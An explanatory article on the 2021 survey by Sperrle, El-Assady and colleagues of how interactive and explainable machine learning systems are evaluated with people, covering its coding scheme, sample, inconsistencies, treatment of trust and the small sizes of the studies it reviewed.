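# "A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning" by Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2021)

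## What did the survey examine, and how were the studies chosen?

*A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (2021) reviews how researchers test interactive and explainable machine learning systems on people. Fabian Sperrle, Mennatallah El-Assady and Daniel Keim of the University of Konstanz wrote it with Grace Guo, Duen Horng Chau and Alex Endert of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Rita Borgo of King's College London. It appeared in *Computer Graphics Forum*, volume 40, issue 3, as a state-of-the-art report (a review of a research area) of EuroVis, a European visualization conference. The authors read 67 papers describing 71 experiments and coded each paper, which means they recorded its value on a fixed set of properties, such as the number of participants or whether anyone measured trust.

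Sperrle and colleagues define human-centered machine learning as treating people and machines as equally important in the design, training and evaluation of systems where each side adapts to the other. For example, *Friend, Collaborator, Student, Manager* (Guzdial, Liao and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool for building Super Mario Bros. levels in which a person and an AI agent take turns adding or removing blocks. In a later version, the agent learns from a penalty when the person deletes one of its blocks and a bonus otherwise. The agent adapts to the person's taste without anyone labeling data, and the person can learn how the agent behaves and plan around it.

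### Two ways to test such a system

Researchers could test the level editor without recruiting anyone by replaying old sessions and checking how often the agent's blocks match the ones people kept. Such a test of the model alone is an algorithm-centered evaluation. Guzdial and colleagues instead ran two human-centered evaluations. In the first, 84 participants each built two levels with two different agents and ranked the agents on how fun, frustrating, challenging, helpful and surprising they were. In the second, 24 participants worked with the adaptive agent and also answered whether they felt it adapting to them and whether they would rather have worked without it. An evaluation is human-centered if it studies people, whether it produces numbers, interview notes or both.

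The distinction comes from Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton (2018), in *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems*. They argue for doing both kinds of evaluation and give an example from their own work. Their tool, EvoGraphDice, helps people explore data with many columns by proposing scatterplots. The user scores each plot from one to five, and an evolutionary algorithm generates new plots from those that scored well. To evaluate the algorithm, they checked whether the search narrowed to one region, how varied the proposed plots were, and how closely the system's predicted scores matched users' scores. To evaluate the human side, they traced people's search strategies and, in a separate study, asked experts to look for known and new facts in their own data.

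Users who scored plots consistently seemed to reach a result faster, a pattern that neither of the two would have shown alone. The speed of convergence therefore seemed to depend partly on the user as well as on the algorithm. Most of the 19 papers that Boukhelifa and colleagues reviewed had evaluated only one aspect of their system.

### Four difficulties

Sperrle and colleagues give four reasons why this research is hard, and each one causes trouble for anybody designing a study.

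They first discuss interdisciplinarity. If the makers of the level editor want to know whether people trust the agent, they need machine learning skills to confirm that the agent changes after a deletion, and human-computer interaction skills to design a sensible session. They also need some psychology to write a questionnaire that measures trust rather than politeness. A team that lacks one of these can still run the study, but it will struggle to interpret the answers.

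These systems are complex and mostly custom-built, and one part can undermine another. A good model may have a clumsy interface, or a weak model a pleasant one, so the team can't tell from a low overall rating which part to fix. A high rating may also be misleading, because participants tend to like what is new and to tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear.

Co-adaptation also makes studies harder to replicate. After a few dozen turns with the level editor, no two participants face quite the same agent, so a second laboratory can repeat the procedure but can't reproduce the system. The length of a session matters too. *VIANA* (2019), a tool by Sperrle, El-Assady and two colleagues, suggests passages of text to people who are marking up arguments, and it learns from both the suggestions they act on and those they ignore. Participants noticed the adaptation but began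 to trust the learned suggestions only late in the task, so a shorter session might have shown only distrust.

The last difficulty is that stakeholders differ in age, culture, education, expertise and personality, all of which affect how they react to a system. One of the coded experiments, by Dasgupta and colleagues, compared scientists' trust in a purpose-built visual tool with their trust in ordinary software such as R or Excel. When the researchers took experience into account, they found significant differences only among participants with little experience, so they would probably have reported no effect if they had recruited only experienced scientists.

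### The preprint that came first

A year before the survey, six of its seven authors (all but Borgo) posted a preprint with a narrower subject. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) examines how researchers evaluate explainable AI (XAI), methods meant to make a model's decisions understandable to people. They searched work from 2015 to 2019 at venues for human-computer interaction, intelligent interfaces, recommender systems and visualization, as well as the machine learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAT*. They ended up with 19 publications that report comparative studies and 35 application papers, which present a system and add some form of evaluation.

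From these they derived dimensions, that is, properties on which one can compare studies, in five groups:

- the user, including expertise, age and personality;
- the explanation, including how much it contains and how faithfully it represents what the model does;
- the model, including the accuracy that users can observe, which may differ from its accuracy on held-out data;
- the task and environment, including how many people a decision affects and how badly;
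- the study design, including time pressure and the way researchers measure trust.

It is useful to distinguish how many people a failure affects from how badly it affects them. A bug that made Alexa speakers laugh at random reached many homes and harmed no one, while a failing car autopilot affects few people and may kill them. Findings about trust from one kind of setting may not carry over to the other.

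The preprint also offers a model of how bias spreads and trust builds along a chain of people. One supplies data, another trains a model on it, a third supplies a method for explaining the model, and a user sees the outputs and explanations. Prejudice in the data passes into the model and then into what the user sees. An explanation may expose the prejudice but cannot remove it, and a faithful explanation of a single decision can still mislead if the model as a whole is poor. Trust builds in the opposite direction, as users come to trust first the outputs, then the model, and eventually whoever provided it.

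Sperrle and colleagues therefore advise experimenters not to tell participants which company made the machine-learning model unless the study can capture the effect, because participants' opinions of the company would influence the results. The researchers' own model, which they call preliminary, is based on reasoning, and the preprint contains no experiment that tests it.

The model also leaves out interaction. Its arrows show dependencies, and the authors state that they did not design it to represent feedback loops. This is a serious omission for the level editor, because the agent learns from the user's deletions. Sperrle and colleagues address this gap in their survey. They write that their early coding, during a pilot phase, focused too much on models and explanations and did not sufficiently cover the effects and timing of interaction, so they started again with new dimensions.

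The survey never cites the preprint there, but the preprint almost certainly reports that pilot. Both began with eight randomly selected papers and arrived at the same five groups. The pilot had 54 papers, the sum of the preprint's 19 and 35.

### Choosing and coding the papers

The authors drew on papers published from 2012 to 2020 in three sources: *IEEE Transactions on Visualization and Computer Graphics* (TVCG) together with the VAST conference on visual analytics, *Computer Graphics Forum*, and CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Visual analytics, the authors' home field, combines interactive graphics with automated analysis to help people reason about data or models. The authors left out short papers and workshop papers, which seldom contain extensive evaluations.

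In the pilot, they searched titles, abstracts and full texts for "machine learning", "interactive machine learning", "trust", "explanation", "interpretable" and close variants. They screened the results by hand, worked out coding guidelines on the eight random papers, and refined the guidelines until the coders agreed. That gave them 32 dimensions. After the change of direction, they added the search terms "human-centered machine learning", "mixed-initiative", "human-in-the-loop" and "intelligible".

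Next came a calibration round. The authors distributed twelve papers so that two people coded each one, and all the coders worked through another two papers in common. They discussed the differences, adjusted the guidelines and moved on to the full set, with a meeting every week to settle doubtful cases. Along the way they dropped six dimensions that no paper reported. They finished with 42 dimensions and the following sample:

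| Venue | Papers collected | Papers coded | Experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TVCG | 64 | 41 | 44 |
| VAST | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| *Computer Graphics Forum* | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| CHI | 41 | 15 | 16 |
| Total | 121 | 67 | 71 |

Four papers contain two relevant experiments each, hence 71. (One figure caption in the article speaks of 71 papers, and the slip has spread to later literature.)

Four rules decided what to exclude. A paper dropped out if:

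- its authors merely walked through a use case of their own without expert feedback, or ran a case study that ignored human factors;
- users could do nothing to the model beyond filtering data points;
- it set out a research agenda or described a workshop, and so evaluated no system;
- it measured results that no study participant had produced.

The use-case rule removed the most papers. It excluded the papers on Google's What-If Tool, which lets people probe a trained model, and on GAN Lab, which Chau, a co-author of the survey, also co-wrote.

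### What the selection leaves out

Because of the use-case rule, every paper in the sample had tested its system on people, so the survey cannot be used to estimate how often researchers run such tests. The sampled papers are also the more conscientious ones, so the properties they left unmeasured are presumably neglected even more in the wider field.

The venue list is a weaker point. It contains no machine learning conference, although the preprint partly justifies this, since its search of ICML and FAT* found no papers that both dealt with machine learning and included a user evaluation. The omission of the conferences on intelligent user interfaces and recommender systems matters more, because twelve of the preprint's 19 comparative publications came from those two. Only one of the 19, a CHI paper by Cheng and colleagues, reappears among the survey's 67. Some of the missing experiments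 were large; one by Yin and colleagues had 1,994 participants. The survey's figures for typical study size therefore partly reflect the venues it searched and its requirement that users be able to influence the model.

Sperrle and colleagues say they reached agreement on the coding by discussion, but they give no agreement statistic in the article or in the summary of results on the project's website. They also do not state how many people coded each paper after the calibration round. *SPHERE* (2025), a later review of 39 papers on systems built around large language models, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This figure is weak evidence because it is based on only two papers, but it does show that trained coders disagreed a fair amount before they discussed their coding.

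A number of this kind would have helped the survey, because its best-known finding depends on judging whether a paper measured a property or only named it as a goal. The survey classifies at least one paper inconsistently. Its results table lists a fraud detection system by Sun and colleagues as only aiming at interpretability, while the running text cites the same paper as an example of evaluating it. One inconsistency doesn't invalidate the analysis of 71 experiments, but it suggests treating small differences between counts with caution.

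At least ten of the 67 papers share an author with the survey. This is unsurprising in a small field, and the survey's authors knew these studies well, but the overlap is uneven. They wrote or co-wrote six of the nine papers that the table lists under pair analytics, a format in which a domain expert works through a task beside someone who operates the software. The survey also singles out a series of three papers by El-Assady, one of its authors, and colleagues as a unique example of comparable study designs. The praise may be fair, but readers should take this connection into account.

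Sperrle and colleagues concede several limits. They considered only human-centered evaluations and call for a companion survey of algorithm-centered ones. Their fixed keyword list will have missed some papers, and the 2012 cutoff excludes much older work on adaptive systems. They also recorded terms such as "trustworthiness" as each paper used them, without checking whether different papers meant the same thing by them.

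Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), who examined 52 papers on visualization for machine learning in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, describe the survey's scope as broader than theirs and its results as less targeted to visualization. They add that nearly half of its papers study explainable AI in laboratory settings, although the survey's own figure for laboratory studies is 37 percent. They are right that the subject matter is broader, since it includes children learning how machine learning works and web users reading explanations of advertisements. However, 52 of the 67 coded papers come from visualization outlets and only 15 from CHI.

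## How does the survey classify a user study?

Sperrle and colleagues describe every experiment under four aspects: how the researchers set it up, which properties of the model and its explanations they considered, how participants interacted with the system, and what the study found. Each aspect has several dimensions. For most of them, the coders picked from a fixed list of values, and they could enter "N/A" where a paper gave no information.

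| Aspect | Group | Dimensions and permitted values | Rows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation setup | Study setup | study type (observation, pair analytics, lab experiment, crowdsourcing); result processing (qualitative, quantitative, both); learning phase (unguided exploration, training, walkthrough, none); time needed | 4 |
| | Participants | domain or dataset expertise and machine learning expertise (low, mid, high, study condition); background; age; gender; number | 6 |
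| | Tasks and data | analysis task (values below); data type (text, images, video, geographic, multivariate) | 2 |
| Models and explanations | Model | quality, perceived quality, transparency, trustworthiness, interpretability, controllability (four codes, below) | 6 |
| | Explanation | transparency, trustworthiness, effectiveness, fidelity (same four codes) | 4 |
| Interactions and guidance | Model manipulation | directness (direct, indirect, both); interaction type and impact (free text) | 3 |
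| | Timing | phase (data selection, preprocessing, training, post-training); frequency (throughout, on demand) | 2 |
| | Guidance | degree (orienting, directing, prescribing); knowledge gap (data, task, method, user, infrastructure); adaptation (content, context, both) | 3 |
| Results | | main finding, interface feedback, interaction feedback (free text) | 3 |

Sperrle and colleagues count 42 dimensions, but their table lists only 33. The text defines 32, omitting participants' background, and the project's website has matching counts of eleven, ten and eight for the first three aspects. Sperrle and colleagues do not explain the difference, but some rows combine two things, such as expertise in a domain and familiarity with a dataset, which may account for part of it.

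The survey classifies a study's analysis task by what participants did in the evaluation, even if the tool was designed for something else. A tool meant for refining models goes under "compare" if participants only compared models with it. The article names eight tasks. During training, people refine a model, diagnose its faults or compare it with others. Afterwards they explore its results, try to understand them, or use the model for a job of their own, such as building a game level. They may also hypothesize about what it would do with different input, or justify one of its decisions. The table has a ninth value, "train", which covers four papers but is missing from the article's list.

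### Properties of models and explanations

Six of the dimensions are properties of a model:

- quality: how correctly the model does its job, for example its accuracy on data with known answers;
- perceived quality ("observed quality" in the table): the quality that users can see, which experimenters may set higher or lower than the real one;
- transparency: users can observe and understand all of the model's inner workings;
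- interpretability: users can understand why the model behaves as it does in given circumstances;
- trustworthiness: users believe that the model is correct;
- controllability: users can correct the model's decisions or change its behavior to match what they expect.

Transparency is more demanding than interpretability, the other property that concerns understanding. A doctor who has seen many of a model's outputs may know when and why it will flag an X-ray without knowing anything about its layers. Sperrle and colleagues therefore treat interpretability as something users arrive at by induction, by forming a mental picture of the system and checking whether it behaves that way.

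An explanation has four properties of its own. It is transparent if users can easily examine how it came about, and trustworthy if they accept it as an honest or correct description of the model. Its effectiveness is how well it conveys the model's decision process, and its fidelity is how faithfully, thoroughly and exactly it represents that process. An explanation can be effective but have low fidelity, or the reverse. RuleMatrix, one of the coded systems, explains a complicated classifier with a list of simpler rules that approximates it. Adding rules brings the list closer to the classifier but makes it harder to read.

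The survey records trust in the model and trust in the explanation separately. Suppose a program sorts emails by sport, files a message about hockey under baseball, and highlights the three words that counted most: "team", "season" and "tickets". If those words did determine the result, the explanation is accurate, and it reveals that the program relies on words that fit either sport. A sensible user would trust the explanation and distrust the program. If researchers asked only about trust in "the system", they would get a low score and might drop a useful explanation. People also make the opposite mistake of accepting explanations too readily. In an experiment by Hohman and colleagues, which the survey also coded, participants readily found reasons for the explanations they saw without first asking whether the explanations were correct.

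For each of the ten properties, the coders could enter one of four codes. "Motivated" means that a paper names the property as a goal but does not test it. "Measured" means that the researchers recorded it as an outcome, and "study condition" that they varied it themselves. "Measured condition" means that they varied it and also recorded how participants perceived it. Take trust in an explanation. Researchers measure it if they ask people whether they believe the explanation. They make it a study condition if they give one group a less believable version, and a measured condition if they do both. (A caption on the project's website swaps "measured" and "measured condition", so the article's definitions are the ones to use.)

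The codes record that a study measured a property, but not how well. A property counts as "measured" whether the study used a carefully tested questionnaire or a few remarks from an interview.

### Interaction and guidance

People manipulate a model directly when, for instance, they select or filter data items on the screen. Indirect manipulation typically involves labeling data or setting the model's parameters. The phase row records when in the machine learning process this happens, but systems that keep learning during use are hard to place in this row. The table puts one such system, the Mario level editor, under training and another, *VIANA*, under post-training.

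The survey takes most of its terms for guidance from *Characterizing Guidance in Visual Analytics* (2017) by Ceneda, Gschwandtner and colleagues. They define guidance as a computer-assisted process that aims to close a gap in the user's knowledge during an analysis. The user may not know which data to look at, which task to do next, which method to apply, who should do the work, or which equipment to use.

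They illustrate the degrees of guidance with a smart car. A car that displays street names and traffic lights is orienting its driver. One that offers turn-by-turn directions with alternative routes is directing, and one that drives itself but lets the driver take over is prescribing. The survey's table classes *VIANA* as orienting and the level editor's agent, which places blocks itself, as prescribing. The survey adds a row for adaptation, which records whether the system learns from feedback to change what it suggests or in what context. It leaves out another distinction that Ceneda and colleagues draw, between users who do not know what result they want and users who know the result but not how to reach it. These users need different help, so the omission makes the survey less useful to anyone designing a test of guidance.

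### One experiment, coded

In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues asked what happens when people see a model's reasons but cannot correct it. They recruited 180 people on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and told them to imagine sorting their boss's email. A simple classifier labeled 20 messages as being about hockey or baseball. Half the participants also saw the three words that most influenced each label. Within each half, one third gave the model no feedback, one third confirmed or corrected its labels, and one third named three words it should use. This made six groups of about 30 people.

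The feedback did not change the model during the session. Participants were told that it would take effect after the 20 emails, and then rated the model on seven-point scales. This design separated the effect of being able to give feedback from the effect of watching a model improve.

The classifier was trained on only 16 emails and labeled 76.5 percent of the test emails correctly. Among the 178 people in the analysis, explanations increased frustration and lowered trust, while both kinds of feedback reduced frustration and raised trust. Smith-Renner and colleagues then repeated the experiment with another 180 people and a classifier that was trained on 200 emails and labeled 94.4 percent correctly. Average trust was 5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the weaker model. Explanations and feedback no longer affected frustration, and they affected trust only in combination. People who had to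 name useful words without seeing the words the model used trusted it less than people who had neither explanations nor feedback.

The survey's table codes the paper as follows. The right-hand column gives the part of the study that each code most plausibly refers to.

| Dimension | Code | In the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study type; result processing | crowdsourcing; both | ratings and written comments |
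| Learning phase | none | |
| Task; data type | diagnose, refine; text | judging and correcting email labels |
| Trustworthiness of the model | measured | "I would trust this model to correctly categorize my boss's emails" |
| Interpretability | measured | "I understand how this model makes decisions" |
| Controllability | study condition | three levels of feedback |
| Effectiveness of the explanation | measured condition | highlighted words or none |
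| Directness; phase | direct; post-training | |
| Quality | no code | 76.5 or 94.4 percent accuracy |
| Perceived quality | no code | rating of whether the model can tell the sports apart |
| Expertise (both rows) | no code | self-ratings on machine learning, hockey and baseball |

The most important missing code is the one for model quality. Smith-Renner and colleagues ran their second study to vary model quality, and the effect of explanations on trust changed with it. A reader searching the table for experiments that varied model quality would find three other papers and miss this one.

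The problem may come from how the coders counted experiments. They counted only one of the survey's CHI papers as two experiments, apparently the one by Guzdial and colleagues, so they probably entered Smith-Renner's two studies as one. Coding them separately would not have solved the problem, because everyone within each study saw the same model. Model quality differs only between the studies, and the scheme has no way to record a comparison between studies. That comparison is also weaker than those within each study, since the researchers did not randomly assign people to the better or worse model. The survey's text describes both studies and their different results, so only readers who rely on the table will be misled.

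The blank expertise rows look like an oversight, because the paper reports that 65 of the first 180 people said they knew nothing about machine learning and that four said they knew a lot.

Controllability is difficult to code here because the survey defines a controllable system as one that lets users correct its decisions or change its behavior, and participants could do neither before rating the model. The researchers varied the opportunity to give feedback, which is different from control. The codes also omit the direction of an effect, so trust would still be coded "measured" if explanations had raised it. The direction goes in the free-text row for main findings, where it is much harder to compare across papers.

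### What the word "trust" covers

Sperrle and colleagues propose the definitions above for the field, but the coders kept each paper's own terms. A paper listed as measuring trustworthiness may therefore not have measured whether users believed the model was correct.

This problem arose in practice in the experiment with the weaker email classifier. Participants who suggested words to the model trusted it more than those who gave no feedback, but rated its accuracy lower, so the trust question measured more than belief that the model was correct.

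In an experiment on loan approval, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) assessed trust with a different set of questions, covering confidence, predictability, reliability, accuracy and efficiency. Average trust rose from 2.98 without explanations to 4.22 with interactive ones. This seems to contradict the result for the weak email classifier, though the two experiments used different models, tasks and questions. The survey's scheme would give both experiments the same code.

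Under the proposed definition, a model is trustworthy if users believe it, even if it is usually wrong. In ordinary English, a trustworthy model is one that deserves trust. The choice is understandable because questionnaires can record belief, but it encourages readers to treat a higher trust score as a better result. When explanations lowered trust in a classifier that mislabeled about one email in four, they may have given people a more accurate view of it.

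The written comments suggest this, since people who had seen explanations complained more often about the weaker model and approved more often of the better one. The percentages that Smith-Renner and colleagues give for the complaints do not match their total, so only the direction is safe to use. The trust ratings are less clear, since explanations alone did not raise trust in the better model. Judging whether trust is warranted requires considering it alongside model quality, but the coders left that row blank for this paper.

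*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites another reason to be cautious about ratings. Earlier researchers argued that neither users' opinions nor tests of their mental models predict well whether an explanation helps a person and a machine work together, and they recommended measuring how well the two perform together.

### How later reviews divide the field

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, make that performance a separate category. They sorted 97 papers by outcome into trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of people and AI. They also separate what users think they understand from what they can demonstrate, for example by predicting the model's output. Explanations tended to improve users' sense of understanding but had mixed effects on demonstrated understanding. Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues use a single row, interpretability,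 for both, so a study that asks users whether they agree with "I understand how this model makes decisions" gets the same code as one that tests their understanding.

Unlike the survey, *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* by Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) writes its own definition for each concept and groups studies by these definitions, whatever words the original papers used. It reviews 65 user studies from the literature up to 2023. It defines trust as users' reliance on the accuracy of the system and its output, which can show in behavior as well as in answers to questions. Shared definitions make the studies easier to compare, but the reviewers concede that they merged terms such as "trust" and "reliance" and may have lost real differences by doing so. Shared definitions also can't fix weak measurements, and only four of the 28 trust questionnaires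 they examined had been even partially validated, meaning checked to see whether the questions measure what they are supposed to.

Like the survey, Mangold and colleagues separate the system from its explanation, but they describe the explanation in more detail. They record whether it consists of text, graphics or numbers, whether it covers one output or the whole model, and whether it works through features, examples or rules. The survey's table has no row for this, so it doesn't show that Smith-Renner's participants saw highlighted words rather than, say, a similar email. Mangold and colleagues also record mental effort, users' prior trust in AI and their intention to use the system again. But they have no categories for guidance, for the phase of machine learning, or for whether users can change the model.

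They also admitted only concepts that occurred in at least five papers. The same rule would have removed explanation fidelity from the survey, because only three of the surveyed papers considered it. It was better to keep the nearly empty row, because a scheme built only from common measurements cannot show what researchers neglect.

### Conversational assistants

The scheme suits tools whose users train, steer or correct a model as part of their work. People who ask a conversational assistant to draft a letter usually do none of this, and their request does not retrain the model. Most studies of these assistants would therefore fall under "use", "text" and "post-training", so those rows could no longer be used to distinguish one study from another.

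Controllability becomes ambiguous. A user who asks for a shorter letter and gets one has changed the system's behavior without changing the model, and this satisfies the survey's definition. It would help to record separately whether a correction lasts for one conversation, carries over to later ones, or alters the model. Researchers should also ask users which of these they believe happens. With the weaker email classifier, 53 percent of the people who had given no feedback expected the model to correct an earlier mistake.

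The degrees of guidance apply well to an assistant, which can point out what a good letter should mention, offer three drafts to choose from, or write and send the letter itself. However, Ceneda and colleagues restrict guidance to help with the next step and exclude explanations of what has already happened, whereas an assistant often provides both in one reply. Explanation fidelity also matters more than before. When a user asks an assistant why it gave an answer, the reply is more generated text, which may convince the user without describing how the model arrived at the answer.

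Unlike the survey's scheme, the *SPHERE* template for language-model systems covers whether researchers tested the model or the whole system, whether people or another language model judged the output, and how the researchers checked their measurements. Its 18 aspects are coarser, though. It lists a trust rating as an example of satisfaction and has no separate entry for explanations. A team testing an assistant could use *SPHERE* for the overall design and add the survey's ten model and explanation properties, writing its own definition of each.

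## What did the 71 experiments leave untested?

Many papers in the survey claim something about a system, such as that users will trust it, and then test something else. Sperrle and colleagues give the example of a tool for exploring fraudulent transactions, which Leite and colleagues developed with a bank. Leite and colleagues list trust, reputation and security among the main concerns of financial institutions, but their evaluation compared the tool with programs such as Excel and Tableau, counted the insights that users reached and noted possible improvements. These results may show that analysts can find suspicious patterns with the tool, but they don't show whether analysts trust it.

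The survey's results table lists the papers behind each code, so readers can count how often this happened. Below, "evaluated" means that a paper's authors measured the property, varied it, or both.

| Property | Only named as a goal | Evaluated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability of the model | 21 | 12 |
| Trustworthiness of the model | 12 | 8 |
| Controllability of the model | 14 | 5 |
| Transparency of the model | 13 | 2 |
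| Quality of the model | 8 | 15 |
| Perceived quality of the model | 6 | 11 |
| Effectiveness of the explanation | 6 | 8 |
| Trustworthiness of the explanation | 2 | 5 |
| Transparency of the explanation | 2 | 2 |
| Fidelity of the explanation | 2 | 1 |

Interpretability was the most common goal, but only 12 of the 33 papers that raised it evaluated it. Only 2 of the 15 papers that raised model transparency evaluated it. Most papers that raised model quality did evaluate it (15 of 23), perhaps because researchers already have standard ways to measure accuracy.

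Only seven of the 67 papers mentioned trust in an explanation, though most of those seven tested it. By comparison, 20 papers mentioned trust in the model. The imbalance is similar in the 2020 preprint by Sperrle and colleagues, where 15 of the 21 comparative studies measured trust in the model, but only 3 of the 17 that included explanations measured trust in the explanation.

The survey's counts are approximate. Its list of papers that name trust as a goal omits Leite and colleagues' paper, even though the survey uses that paper to illustrate the pattern. The table's controllability row includes a paper that appears in no other row. The other rows already account for all 67 papers, so this entry is probably a mistake and the correct count is four. The text's count of seven studies that measured trust in the model leaves out one measured condition, while its figure of 14 percent for interpretability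 seems to include such cases.

Some of the evaluations were also limited. According to the survey's text, only two experiments measured a model's transparency, both by Guzdial and colleagues on the Mario level editor, though the survey's table also lists a diabetes tool by Kwon and colleagues. Guzdial and colleagues did not ask participants in the first experiment how the agents worked. In the second, participants could ask a member of the research team to explain the agent's additions, but only three did. Guzdial and colleagues concluded that they had no meaningful answer on whether explanations help.

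Much of the other evidence consists of participants' remarks. Sperrle and colleagues report that 65 percent of the studies gathered only qualitative results, such as interviews and observations, and that another 26 percent gathered both qualitative and quantitative results. Together these make up the 90 percent that the survey elsewhere gives for qualitative evaluations. A later passage gives 86 percent without explaining the difference, but a recount of the table supports the higher figure. Remarks can reveal a lot about why people distrust a system, but they are a poor basis for concluding that people trust one system more than another.

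Researchers can name a goal in a paper's introduction without promising to test it in that paper. Sperrle and colleagues accept that nobody can evaluate every aspect of a complex system, and they do not accuse anyone of neglecting the untested aspects during development. Even so, someone choosing among these tools would have no evidence for many of the qualities that make them attractive.

### Fidelity

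Sperrle and colleagues write that none of the papers evaluated the fidelity of an explanation, but their table lists one that did. In that paper, Coppers and colleagues built a translation tool called Intellingo, then made a simpler version without a visualization that explained the tool's suggestions. This changed how much explanation people received but did not test whether the explanation matched what the model was doing, so the text is more accurate than the table.

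Part of this gap may be harmless. Researchers can check fidelity without participants, for example by counting how often the rules in RuleMatrix agree with the classifier they explain. A survey of human-centered evaluations would not record such a check. But researchers need participants to find out whether people notice when an explanation is unfaithful.

In the preprint, Sperrle and colleagues found only two studies that manipulated fidelity. They report that one of these, by Eiband and colleagues, found little difference in trust between real explanations and "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but convey nothing about the model. With 30 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, it gives researchers a reason not to treat trust in an explanation as a sign that the explanation is accurate.

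### Guidance

About a third of the evaluations (23) mention that the system guided its users. Sperrle and colleagues say that none of these evaluations specifically set out to evaluate this guidance. They repeat the claim on the project's website, but two of the papers they describe count against it.

In *Comparing visual-interactive labeling with active learning* (2018), Bernard, Hutter and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which items in a dataset someone should label next. In active learning the model picks the items, and in visual-interactive labeling a person picks them from a display of the data. One stated aim was to examine how different visual encodings guide the person's choices. People could do better than active learning if the display separated the classes well, and encodings that showed the model's internal state seemed to improve the results further. The survey itself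 describes this as an extensive, quantitative comparison of techniques for orienting guidance, in which every participant tried four designs. The experiment therefore seems to meet the requirements for an evaluation of guidance.

The other paper, by Guzdial and colleagues, is on the level editor. Their second study asked whether an agent that adapts to its user serves designers better, and Sperrle and colleagues code this agent's additions as guidance. Guzdial and colleagues did not regard the study as an evaluation of the tool, but they investigated how its suggestions affected people.

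However, the survey overstates what they found, reporting that participants noticed the adaptation and preferred it. It also gives the number of participants as 24, which is how many designers the researchers contacted. Sixteen agreed to take part, and 14 finished. Nine of the 14 said that the agent was adapting to them. Eight preferred its behavior in the second session, after it had more time to learn, and six preferred the first. A split of eight to six is no evidence of a preference. Participants also had more practice by the second session, so even a clear result would have been hard to interpret.

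The survey's narrower claim that no paper compared different degrees of guidance still holds. An experimenter could, for instance, give one group of designers an agent that places blocks and another group an agent that only highlights weak spots in a level. None of the 71 experiments made such a comparison, so developers cannot learn from them how forceful a system's suggestions should be.

### What six people can establish

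The evaluations had a median of six participants and a mean of 16, with a range of 1 to 199. According to the project's website, they had six participants "on average", but six is the median. A few large studies raise the mean, and the largest accounts for nearly a fifth of all participants. According to the survey's text, every study reported its number of participants, but the table lists four without one.

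Suppose all six participants in a study prefer a new tool to their old one. If they are a random sample of such users, and the true share who prefer the new tool is *p*, the chance of this result is *p*⁶. When *p* is 54 percent, that chance is about 2.5 percent, the usual cutoff for the lower end of an exact 95 percent confidence interval. The interval therefore runs from about 54 to 100 percent, so the unanimous result is compatible with almost half of all such users not preferring the new tool. If 60 out of 60 participants prefer it, the lower end rises to 94 percent.

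| Result | Lower end of the exact 95% interval |
| --- | --- |
| 5 of 6 prefer the tool | 36% |
| 6 of 6 | 54% |
| 60 of 60 | 94% |

If even one of the six participants doesn't prefer the tool, the study no longer establishes that a majority of users do. Even this calculation assumes that participants are a random sample and say what they think. Experts who have worked with the developers for months meet neither condition very well.

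Larger studies can also be too small. In Guzdial and colleagues' first experiment, the 84 participants were split among three pairs of agents, so only 28 people compared each pair. The researchers reported significant differences in three of 18 comparisons, but their test treated the rankings of the two agents as independent, even though anyone who ranked one agent first had to rank the other second. Counting each person once gives the most lopsided result, 19 to 9, a *p*-value of about 0.09, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

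The scarcity of experts is a reasonable objection to large-scale testing. A tool for pathologists needs to be tested with pathologists, and few of them have time to take part. Sperrle and colleagues accept this and say that researchers should test systems for non-experts at scale, but usually can't do the same with systems for experts. They add that it may be possible to test parts of a system for experts on other people, as long as nobody assumes that the results carry over to experts.

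Small studies are also good at finding faults. If a design flaw affects one user in three, the chance that at least one of six participants encounters it is about 91 percent. For a flaw that affects one user in twenty, the chance falls to about 26 percent. Several of the surveyed studies found useful problems this way. Biologists using a clustering tool by Das and colleagues did not know why it was showing them certain suggestions, and experts testing a tool by Krueger and colleagues asked for direct access to the raw data so they could trust the results. Six people are enough for findings of this kind, but too few to show that a tool increases trust by some amount or that most of its intended users will accept it.

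The preprint's comparative studies were much larger, with a median of 160 participants. Many of them tested recommendations or social media feeds on ordinary users, and Sperrle and colleagues point out that mistakes in such systems mostly affect few people and do little harm. The large samples therefore tend to come from low-stakes settings, while evidence about tools for medicine or fraud detection often comes from a handful of experts.

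### Who took part, and for how long

According to the survey's text, only 20 percent of the studies reported participants' ages, and 31 percent reported gender. Its table puts the age figure slightly higher, at 16 or 17 of the 71 experiments. The survey makes a clearer mistake about gender when it names the paper on the level editor as an example of a study with equal numbers of men and women. That paper's first experiment had 67 men, 16 women and one nonbinary participant, and its second had eight men, four women and two nonbinary participants.

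Sperrle and colleagues found no study that examined personality traits, such as a general propensity to trust, in any depth. People differ in how readily they trust software, so a trust rating reflects the person as well as the tool. These differences roughly even out if researchers randomly assign hundreds of people to two versions of a tool. They matter most in small studies, because with three people in each group, one unusually trusting participant can decide the result.

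The preprint also notes that experimenters often recruit only people in the United States, and that it is unclear how well the findings apply elsewhere. It cites earlier work in which people's preference for personalized explanations varied with their cultural background.

Most studies were also too short to show how trust develops. Only 33 experiments reported how long they took, and half of these took 56 minutes or less. Sperrle and colleagues count just two long-term studies, though they describe a third project that arguably counts as long-term. In that project, Park and colleagues deployed a model-tuning tool inside a company for four months, then interviewed its three most active users. These users were the most likely to have found the tool useful, and people who tried it once and gave up could have told the researchers more about its faults.

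### Later counts

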